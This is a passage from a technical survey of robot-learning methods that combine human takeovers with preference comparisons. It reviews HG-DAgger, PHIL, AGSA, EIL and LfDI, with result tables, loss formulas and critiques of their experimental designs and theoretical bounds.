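| HG-DAgger | Late | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| HG-DAgger | Early | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| HG-DAgger | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| PHIL | Late | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| PHIL | Early | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| PHIL | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

Neither the preview nor the preference loss helped much alone. PHIL's loss did no better than cloning on any task when corrections came late. When they came early, it did much better on the towel and carrot tasks, slightly better on the lemon task, and no better on the banana task.

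The mixed data, from two early and three late episodes, produced the best cloning results, with an average of 52% across the four tasks, almost equal to PHIL's best average of 54%. With the same recordings, PHIL averaged only 12%, below the 16% of the policy that had received no corrections. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the value of mixing depends on the training objective, but they don't explain PHIL's drop. Until someone explains it, PHIL looks fragile, since operators outside an experiment will probably intervene early on some occasions and late on others.

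Early corrections had a clearer effect on the style of movement. A policy that clones late corrections also learns to back up and try again, even when nothing has gone wrong. Over 120 successful attempts, policies trained by HG-DAgger on late corrections made 214 unnecessary recovery movements, while those trained on early corrections made 21. Yet cloning had its highest success rates with mixed data, perhaps because a robot that never sees a recovery doesn't learn how to make one.

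### Learning a reward from takeovers

PPL and PHIL use comparisons to change the policy directly. Comparisons from a takeover can also train a reward model, as in preference-based reinforcement learning. *Deployable Vision-driven UAV River Navigation via Human-in-the-loop Preference Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on a drone that follows a river by camera.

An overseer watched a partly trained policy fly five simulated episodes and overrode 144 of its 846 actions. Each override gave one comparison between two actions in the same state. In the direct version, the comparisons trained the policy. In the reward version, they trained a model R(s,a) with the loss

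$$-\ln S\bigl(R(s,a_h)-R(s,a_n)\bigr)$$

and the policy then learned from the predicted rewards on the steps that nobody had overridden. The combined version, SPAR-H, did both.

SPAR-H earned the highest average reward across five starting positions, and its reward varied least between them. The direct version came second. The reward version barely improved on the original policy, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a safeguard that rejected large policy changes. Their reward model still raised its estimates for acceptable actions shortly before and after an override, so the correction spread to states where the overseer had not intervened. PPL achieves a similar spread by copying labels. The ranking is tentative because it comes from one set of recordings and five starting positions, but it suggests that 144 comparisons of single actions are too few to make learning a reward the better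 approach.

Wang and colleagues also flew SPAR-H on a real drone along 1.7 kilometres of the Wabash River in Indiana, retraining it every ten steps if there had been new overrides. The overseer overrode 23% of the 377 actions, with fewer overrides towards the end. They didn't test any other method on the route, so the decline could be partly because the second half of the river was easier.

### Comparisons from before the takeover

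All these pairs concern what happened, or would have happened, from the takeover onwards. The moments before it are also informative, because the person watched the robot for a while before deciding to act. PVP gives those moments no penalty of their own, and RLIF penalises only the last step before the intervention. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) turns the whole period leading up to a takeover into comparisons.

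The data are 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a real robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The simplest rule assumes that the person thinks the robot's behaviour is getting steadily worse until they intervene, so each state is ranked above the next. If the person takes over at step 50, this rule gives 49 comparisons between neighbouring steps. A second rule assumes that the behaviour first improves and then declines, and the software estimates when it peaked.

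Wang and Fitzgerald compare the corrected path with the path the robot had planned for the period after the takeover. One version compares the two paths as wholes. The other matches 30 points on one path with 30 on the other and compares each pair.

Every version trains a value function, a network that scores how good the robot's behaviour seems to the person. Nobody can observe the true scores, so Wang and Fitzgerald test the networks indirectly, by having them infer where the person wanted the object to go and predict how many seconds remain before the person intervenes. On the first task, a perfect answer has an error of 0.

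| Source of the comparisons | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| After: whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| After: 30 matched points | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Before: steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Before: rise, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

Splitting one comparison of paths into 30 cut the error in inferring the goal by about 90%. Comparisons from before the takeover were better for predicting its timing. The steady-decline rule predicted timing best, although it can't be literally true of a robot that begins by making progress. Comparing every early step with every later one, which would turn the 49 comparisons into 1,176, made the inferred goals less accurate. As with PPL's horizon, adding comparisons stopped helping once they relied on too strong an assumption.

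Wang and Fitzgerald then trained separate networks on the matched points and the steady decline and used them together. On each task, the pair performed about as well as the better network alone, and it was just as accurate for people whose corrections were not in the training data. This is evidence that the timing of a takeover follows patterns that people share.

The tests are easier than the problem a working robot would face. The software used the true goals to train the goal-inference networks, and it received the true goal again when it predicted the timing of the correction. Every recording contained a correction, so the networks had to predict when the person would step in, but not whether they would. Wang and Fitzgerald also did not train a robot on the learned values, so the tests don't show whether the extra comparisons would reduce later takeovers.

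## One scheme with both takeovers and segment comparisons

PPL and PHIL infer a person's preferences from their takeovers. Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy (AGSA) asks the person directly. After steering for a few steps, the person says whether that stretch went better than the last one they steered. Xue, An and Yan designed AGSA for people who steer badly, get tired, or work over a slow connection (*Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*). They assumed that such people can still tell which of two attempts was better.

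AGSA is agent-gated. The comparisons train the gate (the learned rule that calls the person), not the agent, so AGSA is quite different from preference-based reinforcement learning and from HACO or PVP. The full text is a preprint marked as under review, but the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists the work among its 2025 posters.

### How the gate learns when to call

At each step, the gate either leaves the agent in control or calls the person. It has its own Q-function, Q_g, and calls whenever Q_g is higher for calling. The person then says whether the call was justified, steers for T steps (4 in the main experiments), and compares that segment with the previous segment they steered, with a tie allowed.

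The comparisons train a reward model r̂ with the Bradley-Terry formula. For a call, the gate's reward is

$$r_g=I+\lambda\sum_{n=0}^{T-1}\hat r(s_{t+n},a_{t+n})$$

where I is 1 if the person approves of the call and 0 if they don't, and λ is 0.03. For a step on which the agent stays in control, the gate receives only λr̂.

Suppose the car drifts towards the edge of the road and the gate calls the person, who approves the call and steers for four steps with a predicted reward of 0.5 each. The gate's reward is then 1 + 0.03 × 2 = 1.06. If the gate had left the agent in control for a step with a predicted reward of 0.1, its reward would have been 0.003. Approval outweighs predicted reward in any single decision, but predicted reward counts at every step. With γ = 0.99, a lasting improvement of 0.5 per step adds 0.03 × 0.5 × 100 = 1.5 to the discounted total, which is more than one approval adds.

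Asking for approval after the call gives the person time to think. Xue and colleagues contrast this with "failure detection", in which a gate imitates when people chose to intervene, including when they were tired or overcautious. They illustrate this with four moments from one MetaDrive drive. The car was safe at the first and last moments and pointed the wrong way at the two in between. A gate based on uncertainty missed one of the dangerous moments, and the failure-detection gate signaled a call at the last, safe one. AGSA's gate called at both dangerous moments, though its tendency to call was still slightly too high at the end.

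However, the questions don't cover calls the gate should have made but didn't, because the person gives an opinion only when the gate calls. If the car hits a cone while the person is looking elsewhere, the gate can learn from the mistake only if the reward model, which has been trained on the person's driving, happens to predict a low reward there. Approvals also can't train a good gate by themselves, because an unjustified call scores 0 instead of a penalty, and a gate that maximised approvals would do best with an agent that constantly needed rescuing.

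The sum in the formula also makes the gate depend on a constant in the reward that comparisons leave undetermined. Adding 1 to every predicted reward changes no comparison, but it adds 0.12 to the reward for a four-step call and only 0.03 to the reward for a step by the agent. Since the published algorithm treats the call as one decision, the gate could call more or less often for reasons unrelated to the person's judgement.

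The agent's own reward is −1 for the step before a call and 0 for its other steps. This is the same penalty as in RLIF, except that the gate triggers it. If the gate calls at step 50, the agent gets −1 for step 49, learns nothing from steps 50 to 53 while the person drives, and resumes at step 54 wherever the person has left the car. Unlike RLIF, AGSA discards the person's steps, so the agent learns neither good nor bad driving from them.

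### Novices with delayed controls

Xue and colleagues tested AGSA in MetaDrive with college students who could use a keyboard but had little or no experience of the simulator. The software added random delays to the controls and sometimes sped up the simulation, to mimic remote driving. Each method had 20,000 environment steps and three training runs. The baselines included two human-gated methods, PVP and RLIF, and three agent-gated ones. Ensemble-DAgger calls for human help when copies of the policy disagree, BCVA does so when the estimated prospect of reaching the goal gets too low, and failure detection imitates people's decisions to intervene.

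| Method | Steps of human involvement | Safety cost, whole training | Safety cost per test drive | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 20,000 | 64 | 6.05 | 17% |
| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 3.90 | 19% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 17,300 | 55 | 8.38 | 0% |
| BCVA | 12,900 | 74 | 5.04 | 6% |
| Failure detection | 9,400 | 66 | 1.92 | 0% |
| AGSA | 7,900 | 51 | 5.78 | 40% |

The safety cost goes up when the car hits something or leaves the road. "Human involvement" includes monitoring as well as steering. AGSA needed a person for 40% of the steps and produced an agent that succeeded about twice as often as the human-gated agents.

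AGSA's training cost was about 20% lower than that of PVP and RLIF (2.6 per thousand steps against 3.2), even though nobody was watching for most of the training. Constant supervision may do little to lower the cost when the supervisor is a beginner whose key presses arrive late, because such a person is poor at preventing crashes and may cause some. The totals don't show whether the human or the agent was driving during each crash. Ensemble-DAgger's cost of 55 differs from AGSA's by no more than the variation between runs, so a low training cost is not unique to AGSA.

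The low success rates also reflect the difficult conditions. In Cai and colleagues' experiments with practised supervisors and no added delay, PVP reached 46% success after 10,000 steps, compared with 17% after 20,000 here. AGSA's lead is evidence that it works better with bad steering and late reactions, but it provides little evidence about which method is better when the person drives well.

Safety in deployment did not improve along with success. AGSA's agent had a higher safety cost per test drive than RLIF's, 5.78 against 3.90, although runs varied enough that the difference could be chance. The higher cost may be partly due to driving farther, since AGSA's agent earned an average return of 264 and RLIF's earned 170. Per 100 points of return, a rough measure of progress along the road, the safety cost was 2.2 for AGSA, 2.3 for RLIF and 3.5 for PVP. Failure detection had the lowest cost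 per drive of the methods in the table, but its agent never reached the destination. An agent that commits several violations on a typical drive is far from safe enough to deploy.

The count of human involvement also leaves out the time spent answering questions. If every call lasted four steps, as the paper's settings imply, 7,900 steps amount to nearly 2,000 calls, each followed by two questions. The comparisons alone would take more than two hours at four seconds each, a typical figure for Christiano and colleagues' raters. Watching the other 12,100 steps would have taken about 20 minutes at MetaDrive's usual ten steps per second.

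AGSA's comparisons should be quicker, because people remember what they have just done and don't have to watch clips. But Xue and colleagues say that no experiment lasted longer than 30 minutes. That leaves less than a second for each call and its questions, unless a training run was spread over several sessions or people often skipped the questions. Four steps is also only 0.4 seconds of driving, hardly enough for a surprised novice to see the problem and correct it. The paper doesn't report how long the judgements took, so the saving in human time is unproven.

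Participants found the scheme less demanding. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on devotion (how hard they had to concentrate), anxiety and performance.

| | PVP | RLIF | Failure detection | AGSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devotion (lower is better) | 4.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Anxiety (lower is better) | 3.5 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Performance (higher is better) | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.5 |

Failure detection, which involves no comparisons, scored nearly as well as AGSA on devotion and anxiety, so the relief seems to come from agent gating, and the comparisons at least didn't undo it. Xue and colleagues attribute the lower stress to people no longer feeling directly responsible for safety violations, but someone has to be responsible for a real car. The performance question was about solving the task with few violations. AGSA scored 4.5 on it despite succeeding on only 40% of test drives, so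 the participants were probably judging it relative to the other methods. The paper doesn't give the number of participants.

### Which input does the work

Xue and colleagues tested what each input contributes, using simulated humans and three simulated bodies: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah. A trained policy of low, medium or high skill did the steering. Software answered the comparisons using the true reward and decided on approvals using an expert's value function. A score of 100 corresponds to a reference expert and 0 to random actions. The figures below are averages over the three skill levels, with four runs at each.

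| Version | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AGSA | 94 | 118 | 87 |
| No comparisons | 72 | 36 | 83 |
| No approvals | 82 | 100 | 85 |
| Gate copies intervention decisions | 90 | 6 | 77 |
| Gate uses disagreement between policies | 81 | 18 | 22 |
| Agent trained on the learned reward | −3 | 96 | 83 |
| RLIF | 92 | 83 | 16 |

Comparisons matter more than approvals on all three bodies. The largest effect is on Walker2d, where removing comparisons lowers the score from 118 to 36. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because scores without comparisons varied wildly between runs, but the full version scored higher and varied far less. When Walker2d falls, it loses everything it could have earned later, and approvals alone don't penalize the gate for that loss. HalfCheetah's episodes can't end early, which may be why its gate performs almost as well without comparisons.

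Like RLIF's agents, AGSA's could perform far better than the steering they received. On Walker2d with the least skilled steering, rated at about 15%, AGSA scored 114 and RLIF 115. AGSA's advantage over RLIF comes mainly from HalfCheetah and from Walker2d with better steering, where RLIF's results were erratic.

However, the simulation favors AGSA. The method's premise is that people judge better than they steer, and the simulated human steers imperfectly but compares segments without error. RLIF received no comparisons, only interventions timed by an imperfect value function. The results show that good comparisons produce a good gate, but they can't show that people provide good comparisons. Xue and colleagues did not repeat the ablations with their human participants.

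Such a gate can also be trained without comparisons. In Cai and colleagues' robot-gated method, the gate learns to assign a high value to calling the expert when the agent's action differs from the expert's, and a lower value as the agent becomes proficient. They report a 40% improvement over Thrifty-DAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. This gate relies on the expert acting well, whereas AGSA's comparisons can rank a bad rescue low. Xue and colleagues didn't include Cai and colleagues' method among their baselines, so it is unclear how much the comparisons would add when the person is competent.

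Training the agent on the learned reward replaces the −1 penalties with the predictions of r̂, and on Hopper the score falls from 94 to −3. Xue and colleagues say that preference-based methods train their agents this way. But the reward model saw only segments that the simulated human had steered, whereas in standard preference-based learning it sees the agent's own behaviour, so this is not a direct test of those methods. The model had to extrapolate to everything the agent does and the human doesn't, which Xue and colleagues give as the main reason for the poor results. The extrapolation harms the gate less because the gate only has to choose between two options.

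The other two bodies fit this explanation fairly well. On HalfCheetah, the learned reward produced scores of 71, 85 and 94 as steering skill increased, compared with 83, 89 and 90 for the full method. With skilled steering, the "failed" variant scored higher. The undetermined constant may have contributed to the poor result on Hopper by making an early fall look like the best plan. It can't fully explain that result, because Walker2d's episodes also end with a fall and its agent still scored 96.

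A fair test would let the rater compare the agent's own segments. PEBBLE did this with 1,400 comparisons per locomotion task. AGSA needed about 30,000 steps of simulated human steering to converge on Walker2d. At four steps per call, that is about 7,500 calls, each with its own comparison. The tasks differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but AGSA appears to need more comparisons than PEBBLE.

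Raising the takeover length T from 4 to 10 cut the average score from 94 to 31 on Hopper and from 118 to 64 on Walker2d. Xue and colleagues suggest that longer takeovers leave the agent with less familiar data, and that bad steering can end the episode. If the same held for driving, AGSA would work worst with takeovers of the length people find natural. Changing λ to 0.01 or 0.1 made much less difference.

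### What the bounds promise

Xue and colleagues prove one bound for training and another for the finished agent. Let J be the expected return under the true reward r, π the agent's policy, π_h the person's steering and π_b the mixture that controls the car during training. Then

$$J(\pi_b)\ge\max\{J(\pi_h),J(\pi)\}-\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

$$\epsilon=\max_{s,a}\,\lvert r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)\rvert$$

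The gate is meant to pick whichever driver would do better from each moment on, so the mixture should do at least as well as either driver alone, apart from errors in the learned reward. As in Hu and colleagues' bound, those errors can shift a value estimate by up to ε/(1 − γ). The estimates for calling and not calling can be wrong in opposite directions, which gives the factor of 2. The gate can then pick the worse driver at every step, which adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

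The appendix restates the theorem with ε in place of 2ε, but the proof that follows ends with 2ε, so the version in the main text is correct. The difference hardly matters in practice. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, as in the experiments, the best possible return is 100 and the error term is 20,000ε. The guarantee is therefore vacuous once the reward error reaches 0.005, or 0.01 with the smaller constant.

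ε is the reward model's largest error anywhere, including in states that no comparison has covered, and training on comparisons isn't designed to make it small. A reward model that ranks everything perfectly but overestimates every reward by 5 has an ε of 5 and an error term of 100,000. Xue and colleagues nevertheless call a bounded reward error a milder assumption than earlier methods needed.

That weakness is easy to repair in theory. Shifting all rewards by a constant, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change which driver the gate in the proof ranks higher, so ε could be measured after choosing the best shift and scale. The repair works because the gate in the proof is simpler than the real one. Its calls all last one step, and it leaves out the approvals, which dominate the real gate's immediate reward.

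The bound for the finished agent concerns the policy π̃ that best avoids calls:

$$J(\tilde\pi)\ge J(\pi_h)-\frac{4\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The printed proof of this result contains sign errors. An agent that avoids calls makes the gate's value for not calling at least as high as its value for calling. Given the possible errors, the agent's action could still be worse than the mixture's by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). The proof drops the minus sign and says the action must be better by that amount. This would imply that the agent outperforms the person by a margin that grows as the reward model gets worse. Restoring the minus signs gives the stated theorem.

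A shorter argument gives a bound with 2ε instead of 4ε. If the gate has adapted fully to the finished agent and never calls, the mixture is simply the agent, so the bound for training applies to it directly. This argument requires that the agent can avoid every call from a fully trained gate. Even then, the bound guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as the person steers, which isn't much if the person is a novice with delayed controls.

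A corollary on safety replaces the reward with a cost and states that the mixture causes little more harm than the safer of the two drivers. Here ε becomes the largest gap between the predicted reward and the cost. Taken literally, this means an accurate model would predict high rewards for harmful actions and the gate would favor them, so the definition must be meant to use the negative of the cost. Even then, one reward model can't match both the task reward and the negative cost unless they are the same. If people compare segments partly by progress, as seems likely, the corollary doesn't guarantee safety.

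### Comparisons that also cover demonstrations

AGSA's reward model lacked examples of the agent's own behaviour. *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) describes FAPL, an earlier system for robots that move among pedestrians. FAPL puts demonstrations and exploration into the same pool and lets people compare both. People steer only in separate demonstrations before reward learning begins, and never take over from the agent.

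The robot has to reach its goal without collisions and without making people uncomfortable, which is hard to express as a formula. FAPL gathers three kinds of input:

- The researchers steered the simulated robot to its goal 500 times with a keyboard. These demonstrations supply considerate, natural movement that a robot would rarely discover by itself.
- The robot explored for 3,000 episodes with a novelty reward much like PEBBLE's. This supplies variety, including the collisions and near misses that careful demonstrators avoid.
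- Ten raters, all students or professionals in robotics, made 1,500 comparisons of segments about 15 seconds long. These determine the reward for everything in the pool.

The software stores the demonstrations without any reward, so they aren't assumed to be correct, and a rater can mark down a clumsy one like any other segment. AGSA protects its agent from bad steering by discarding the steered steps, while FAPL keeps them and uses the comparisons to separate good steps from bad. FAPL's agent then trains on the learned reward with SAC, as in ordinary preference-based learning.

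Wang and colleagues compared FAPL with a version that had neither demonstrations nor the exploration phase but received 1,500 comparisons of its own, and with methods trained on a hand-written reward. SARL was the best of the latter at keeping its distance. With 15 simulated pedestrians, the results were:

| Method | Time spent too close to someone | Time to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| SARL, hand-written reward | 25.1% | 38.7 s |
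| Comparisons only | 6.1% | 31.9 s |
| FAPL | 4.8% | 34.1 s |

Most of the improvement came with the comparisons. The demonstrations and exploration together brought a little more improvement and sped up learning after the first 3,000 episodes or so, but they added about two seconds per trip. The researchers removed both at once, so the experiment doesn't show which helped. Part of the gap to SARL comes from the test's stricter distance threshold. The hand-written reward penalises the robot for coming within 0.2 metres of a person, while the test counts anything within 0.3 metres as too close.

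FAPL required considerable human time. Watching 1,500 pairs of 15-second segments side by side would take more than six hours at normal speed. If each demonstration took about as long as one of the trained robot's trips, the 500 demonstrations would add around four hours. The study doesn't report how many collisions occurred during training, which took place entirely in simulation, so it can't show whether the demonstrations made learning safer.

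Ten other people then walked around a real robot controlled by each of the three methods, without knowing which one was active. Those who came close to the robot rated FAPL highest for comfort and naturalness. One participant liked that FAPL turned aside early to make room, and another complained that SARL kept stopping abruptly. To protect the hardware, the researchers had programmed the robot to stop whenever a policy's command would turn it more than 90 degrees, which may have caused some of the sudden stops.

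## Takeovers and comparisons tested in the same environments

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) collected both takeovers and segment comparisons from people on the same three driving tasks, with at least as many comparisons as takeovers. Few other studies allow such a direct comparison. However, Zhu, Meger and Dudek mainly wanted to improve how agents learn from takeovers, because people often take over late.

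### Treating the steps before a takeover as mistakes

HG-DAgger trains only on the steps where the person steers, so its agent learns to recover from mistakes but not to avoid them. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which also uses the steps where the agent drives.

EIL assumes that the person lets the agent continue as long as they consider its states and actions good enough, and takes over as soon as they don't. The software can therefore label every step without asking the person questions. It labels the last few steps before a takeover as bad and the earlier ones as good, and it trains the agent to copy the person's actions during takeovers.

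The agent gives each action a score Q(s,a) and picks the action with the lowest one. Despite the letter, this score is not an expected return. It is a cost that only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold B:

$$\ell_{\text{good}}=\max\bigl(0,\,Q(s,a)-B\bigr)\qquad \ell_{\text{bad}}=\max\bigl(0,\,B-Q(s,a)\bigr)$$

$$\ell_{\text{copy}}=\sum_{a'}\max\bigl(0,\,Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a')\bigr)$$

With B = 0, a score of −0.3 adds nothing to the loss on a good step and 0.3 on a bad one. The third loss applies during takeovers and pushes the score of the person's action a_h below the scores of the alternatives. HG-DAgger in effect uses only this third loss. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the method, includes a counterexample in which an agent copies the recoveries perfectly but is very bad at avoiding situations that require them.

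Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a real one-tenth-scale car that had to turn a sharp corner while a human expert supervised. HG-DAgger reliably avoided collisions after 560 steps, 223 of them under human control. EIL needed 1,120 steps, 311 under human control. After 24 rounds of training, however, HG-DAgger's car still wove from side to side. Its steering had a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human. On the real car, EIL's extra labels made the steering smoother but did not speed up learning. In simulation, with a simulated human, EIL learned faster than HG-DAgger, whether measured by total steps or by steps under human control.

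Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) extend the idea in *MILE* with an explicit model of how interventions arise. Their agent can learn how good an action is in a given state whether or not the person intervenes, and they report that it learned a policy from only a handful of interventions.

### What late takeovers cost

EIL requires researchers to decide in advance how many steps before a takeover to count as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose the last 15, or about three metres of driving, because the car's controller planned 15 steps ahead. They also told their expert to intervene as consistently as possible. Zhu and colleagues found that their supervisors often intervened late without being told to. Some didn't react in time, some waited to see whether the agent would recover, and some took over when the crash was already unavoidable.

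Suppose the car starts to drift at step 20. If the person takes over at step 30, a 15-step window marks steps 16 to 30 as bad, which covers the whole drift and only four harmless steps. If the person takes over at step 50, the window covers steps 36 to 50, and EIL labels the first 16 steps of the drift as good. A wider window would cover more of the drift when the takeover is late, but it would also mislabel more harmless steps when the takeover is prompt. A 30-step window would mark 19 harmless steps as bad for the takeover at step 30.

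The labels may be unreliable even when the window has the right length, because people tend to take over when progress stalls. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, the robot's actions at the moment of a takeover were about as good, relative to the best available action, as its actions at other times. The supervisors' steering was also worse than ordinary human demonstrations, which is a problem for any method that copies it.

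Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delaying takeovers on a simulated humanoid. A trained expert policy replaced the human because the humanoid is too hard for a person to steer. The expert took over when the accumulated difference between its actions and the agent's reached a set threshold, so a higher threshold meant a later takeover. The researchers then trained HG-DAgger on equally large sets of expert data.

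| Delay of the takeovers | Average reward | Terminations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.1 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.3 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.7 |

High takeover delay lowered the reward by 20% and tripled the terminations (the paper gives no unit for these). The amount of expert data was the same, so the loss came from its content. This is the clearest evidence that agents learn less from late takeovers, although a simulated human's delays are much more regular than a distracted person's.

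A takeover can also come too early. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TimelyDAgger* that an early takeover fills the data with behaviour the robot has already mastered, while a late one leaves out part of what it still has to learn. Their method is agent-gated and uses the expert's first few actions to check whether it called at the right time. If the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement, the software treats the call as late and lowers the threshold for the next one. If the expert does what the robot would have done anyway, the software raises the threshold. With equal numbers of expert actions, the method succeeded more often than the alternatives in most of the settings tested.

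### Ranking segments by how far things had gone

Under a human gate, nobody can adjust the timing by changing a threshold, so Zhu and colleagues ask the person about it. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), assumes that the person mentally adds up the cost of the agent's mistakes over the last w steps and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance α. An attentive person has a low α and a distracted one a high α. After each takeover, or after all the data are in, the person rates α on a four-point scale:

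| Rating | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a small deviation |
| 2 | A serious mistake, such as one that would lead to a crash within ten steps |
| 3 | A critical state, in which the episode will end unless someone acts at once |
| 4 | The car has crashed, or the person can't prevent it from crashing |

The scale measures danger more than delay. If the agent suddenly swerves towards another car, even an attentive person's takeover will get a 3. This doesn't harm the method, because it needs a measure of how bad the segment was.

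The software then compares segments of w steps. Let b be 1 if a segment ended in a takeover and 0 if it didn't. Segment σ_i ranks as costlier than σ_j if

$$b_i=1,\qquad b_j=0,\qquad \alpha_i\ge\alpha_j$$

The reasoning is that the takeover segment had a cost above α_i, while the uneventful segment had a cost of at most α_j, the tolerance in effect when it was recorded. So a takeover rated 3 ranks as worse than an uneventful segment from a drive with a tolerance of 2. A takeover rated 1 can't be ranked against an uneventful segment from a drive with a tolerance of 3, because the person may have let a larger mistake pass on that drive.

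Late takeovers produce the most comparisons because a takeover rated 4 ranks above every uneventful segment in the data. Zhu and colleagues also let the agent drive with nobody watching and automatically rated each crash 4. This adds comparisons without human work but would be unacceptable with a real car.

The rankings can be correct even if some steps before a takeover were good. Steady driving in the middle of the lane occurs both in segments that ended in a takeover and in those that didn't, so giving it a high cost would not help to tell them apart. Drifting occurs mostly in segments that ended in a takeover, so it should get a high cost, whether the drift began five or 30 steps before the person reacted.

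### From rankings to a policy

The learned cost c(s,a) is a reward model with the sign reversed. With C(σ) for the sum of c over a segment, LfDI uses the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that one segment is costlier than another and adds a second loss:

$$L_{\text{cost}}=-\beta\ln\frac{e^{C(\sigma_i)}}{e^{C(\sigma_i)}+e^{C(\sigma_j)}}+\bigl(c(s,a_h+\epsilon)-\lVert\epsilon\rVert\bigr)^2$$

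The second part, the "noisy expert" loss, applies only where the person steered. It adds random noise to the person's action and trains the model to predict a cost equal to the size of the noise. If the noise changes the acceleration by 0.3 and the steering by 0.4, the predicted cost should be 0.5. For the person's own action, it should be about 0.

The policy then minimises

$$L_\pi=c\bigl(s,\pi(s)\bigr)^2+\lVert\pi(s)-a_h\rVert^2$$

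where π(s) is the action the policy chooses. The first term applies in every recorded state and the second, ordinary behaviour cloning, only where the person steered. (Both formulas also have a small penalty on the size of the network's weights.)

Without the noisy expert loss, LfDI did very badly. Zhu and colleagues say that the rankings alone constrain the cost too little. A more specific explanation is that the policy's loss squares the cost. Comparisons don't change if the same constant is added to every cost, so the model could give safe actions a cost of −5 and dangerous ones a cost of 0 and still rank every pair correctly. A policy that minimises the squared cost would then choose the dangerous actions. The noisy expert loss prevents this by fixing the zero point.

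The cloning term is important for another reason. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show that avoiding interventions defines a task only if the person intervenes against almost everything that is wrong. In one of their tests, the supervisor stopped a simulated lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, which penalises nothing but interventions, learned to stay off the ground altogether. The lander touched down successfully when training also penalised departures from a prior policy π₀ that already knew something about the task:

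$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\bigl(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi(s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_0(s_t)]\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here φ is the probability of an intervention, D_KL measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old policy's, and ω weights that difference. In LfDI, the person's driving serves as π₀. The policy learns its goal from that driving and learns what to avoid from the cost.

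### Results on three roads

Human experts supervised the agent in highway-env, a simple top-down traffic simulator. On Highway, the car must drive as far as possible along a busy four-lane road within 500 steps. On Roundabout, it must enter and take the correct exit, and on Intersection, it must turn left across traffic. An episode ends early if the car collides with another vehicle, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side.

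All methods trained on the same kinds of human driving, including full demonstrations and takeovers. HG-DAgger imitated this driving. The "noisy expert" agent also used a cost model trained only with the noisy-expert loss. The comparison agent used the same loss plus people's answers to 2,200 segment comparisons on Highway, 800 on Roundabout and 1,000 on Intersection. To choose the pairs, the software trained five cloned policies on different parts of the data and picked the segments where the policies' actions differed most. For EIL, Zhu and colleagues tried several windows and settled on labelling a step as good only if it came more than 30 steps before a takeover.

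| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: terminated | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: terminated | Intersection: completed | Intersection: terminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 130 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Noisy expert | 381 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons | 513 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
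| LfDI | 928 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

On Highway, the comparison agent and HG-DAgger performed about equally, while LfDI drove almost twice as far and crashed or left the road much less often. LfDI had about 0.4 terminations per 1,000 units of distance, compared with 1.6 for the comparison agent and 1.7 for HG-DAgger. Its average speed was only about 5% below HG-DAgger's, so excessive caution doesn't explain the difference. EIL drove fastest and never completed an episode. Zhu and colleagues attribute these failures to the late takeovers, which lead EIL to treat dangerous steps as safe.

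The comparison agent did slightly better than HG-DAgger on Roundabout, but the gaps were smaller than one standard deviation. LfDI did best there too. Completion rates on Intersection were nearly the same for all methods, probably because the simulator's other cars sometimes crash into each other and block the road, so even an expert can't always get through. LfDI still had the fewest terminations.

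The last three rows of the table are the most useful to compare because these agents used the same kind of cost model and policy loss and differed mainly in where their rankings came from. The noisy expert had no rankings, the comparison agent got them by asking people about pairs of segments, and LfDI derived them from takeovers. Asking people increased distance clearly on Highway, moderately on Roundabout and not at all on Intersection. Rankings from takeovers helped more on all three roads.

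LfDI probably does better partly because it gets more rankings from each answer, as PPL does, but without relying on predicted states. One comparison gives one ranked pair, whereas LfDI can pair one takeover with every eligible uneventful segment, so 2,200 takeovers and 1,000 such segments could give up to 2.2 million pairs. The study matched the number of questions people answered but not the number of rankings the model could learn from.

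Zhu and colleagues also changed parts of LfDI on Highway:

| Version | Distance | Terminated |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 928 | 0.34 |
| Several cost models instead of one | 970 | 0.28 |
| No unsupervised drives | 833 | 0.50 |
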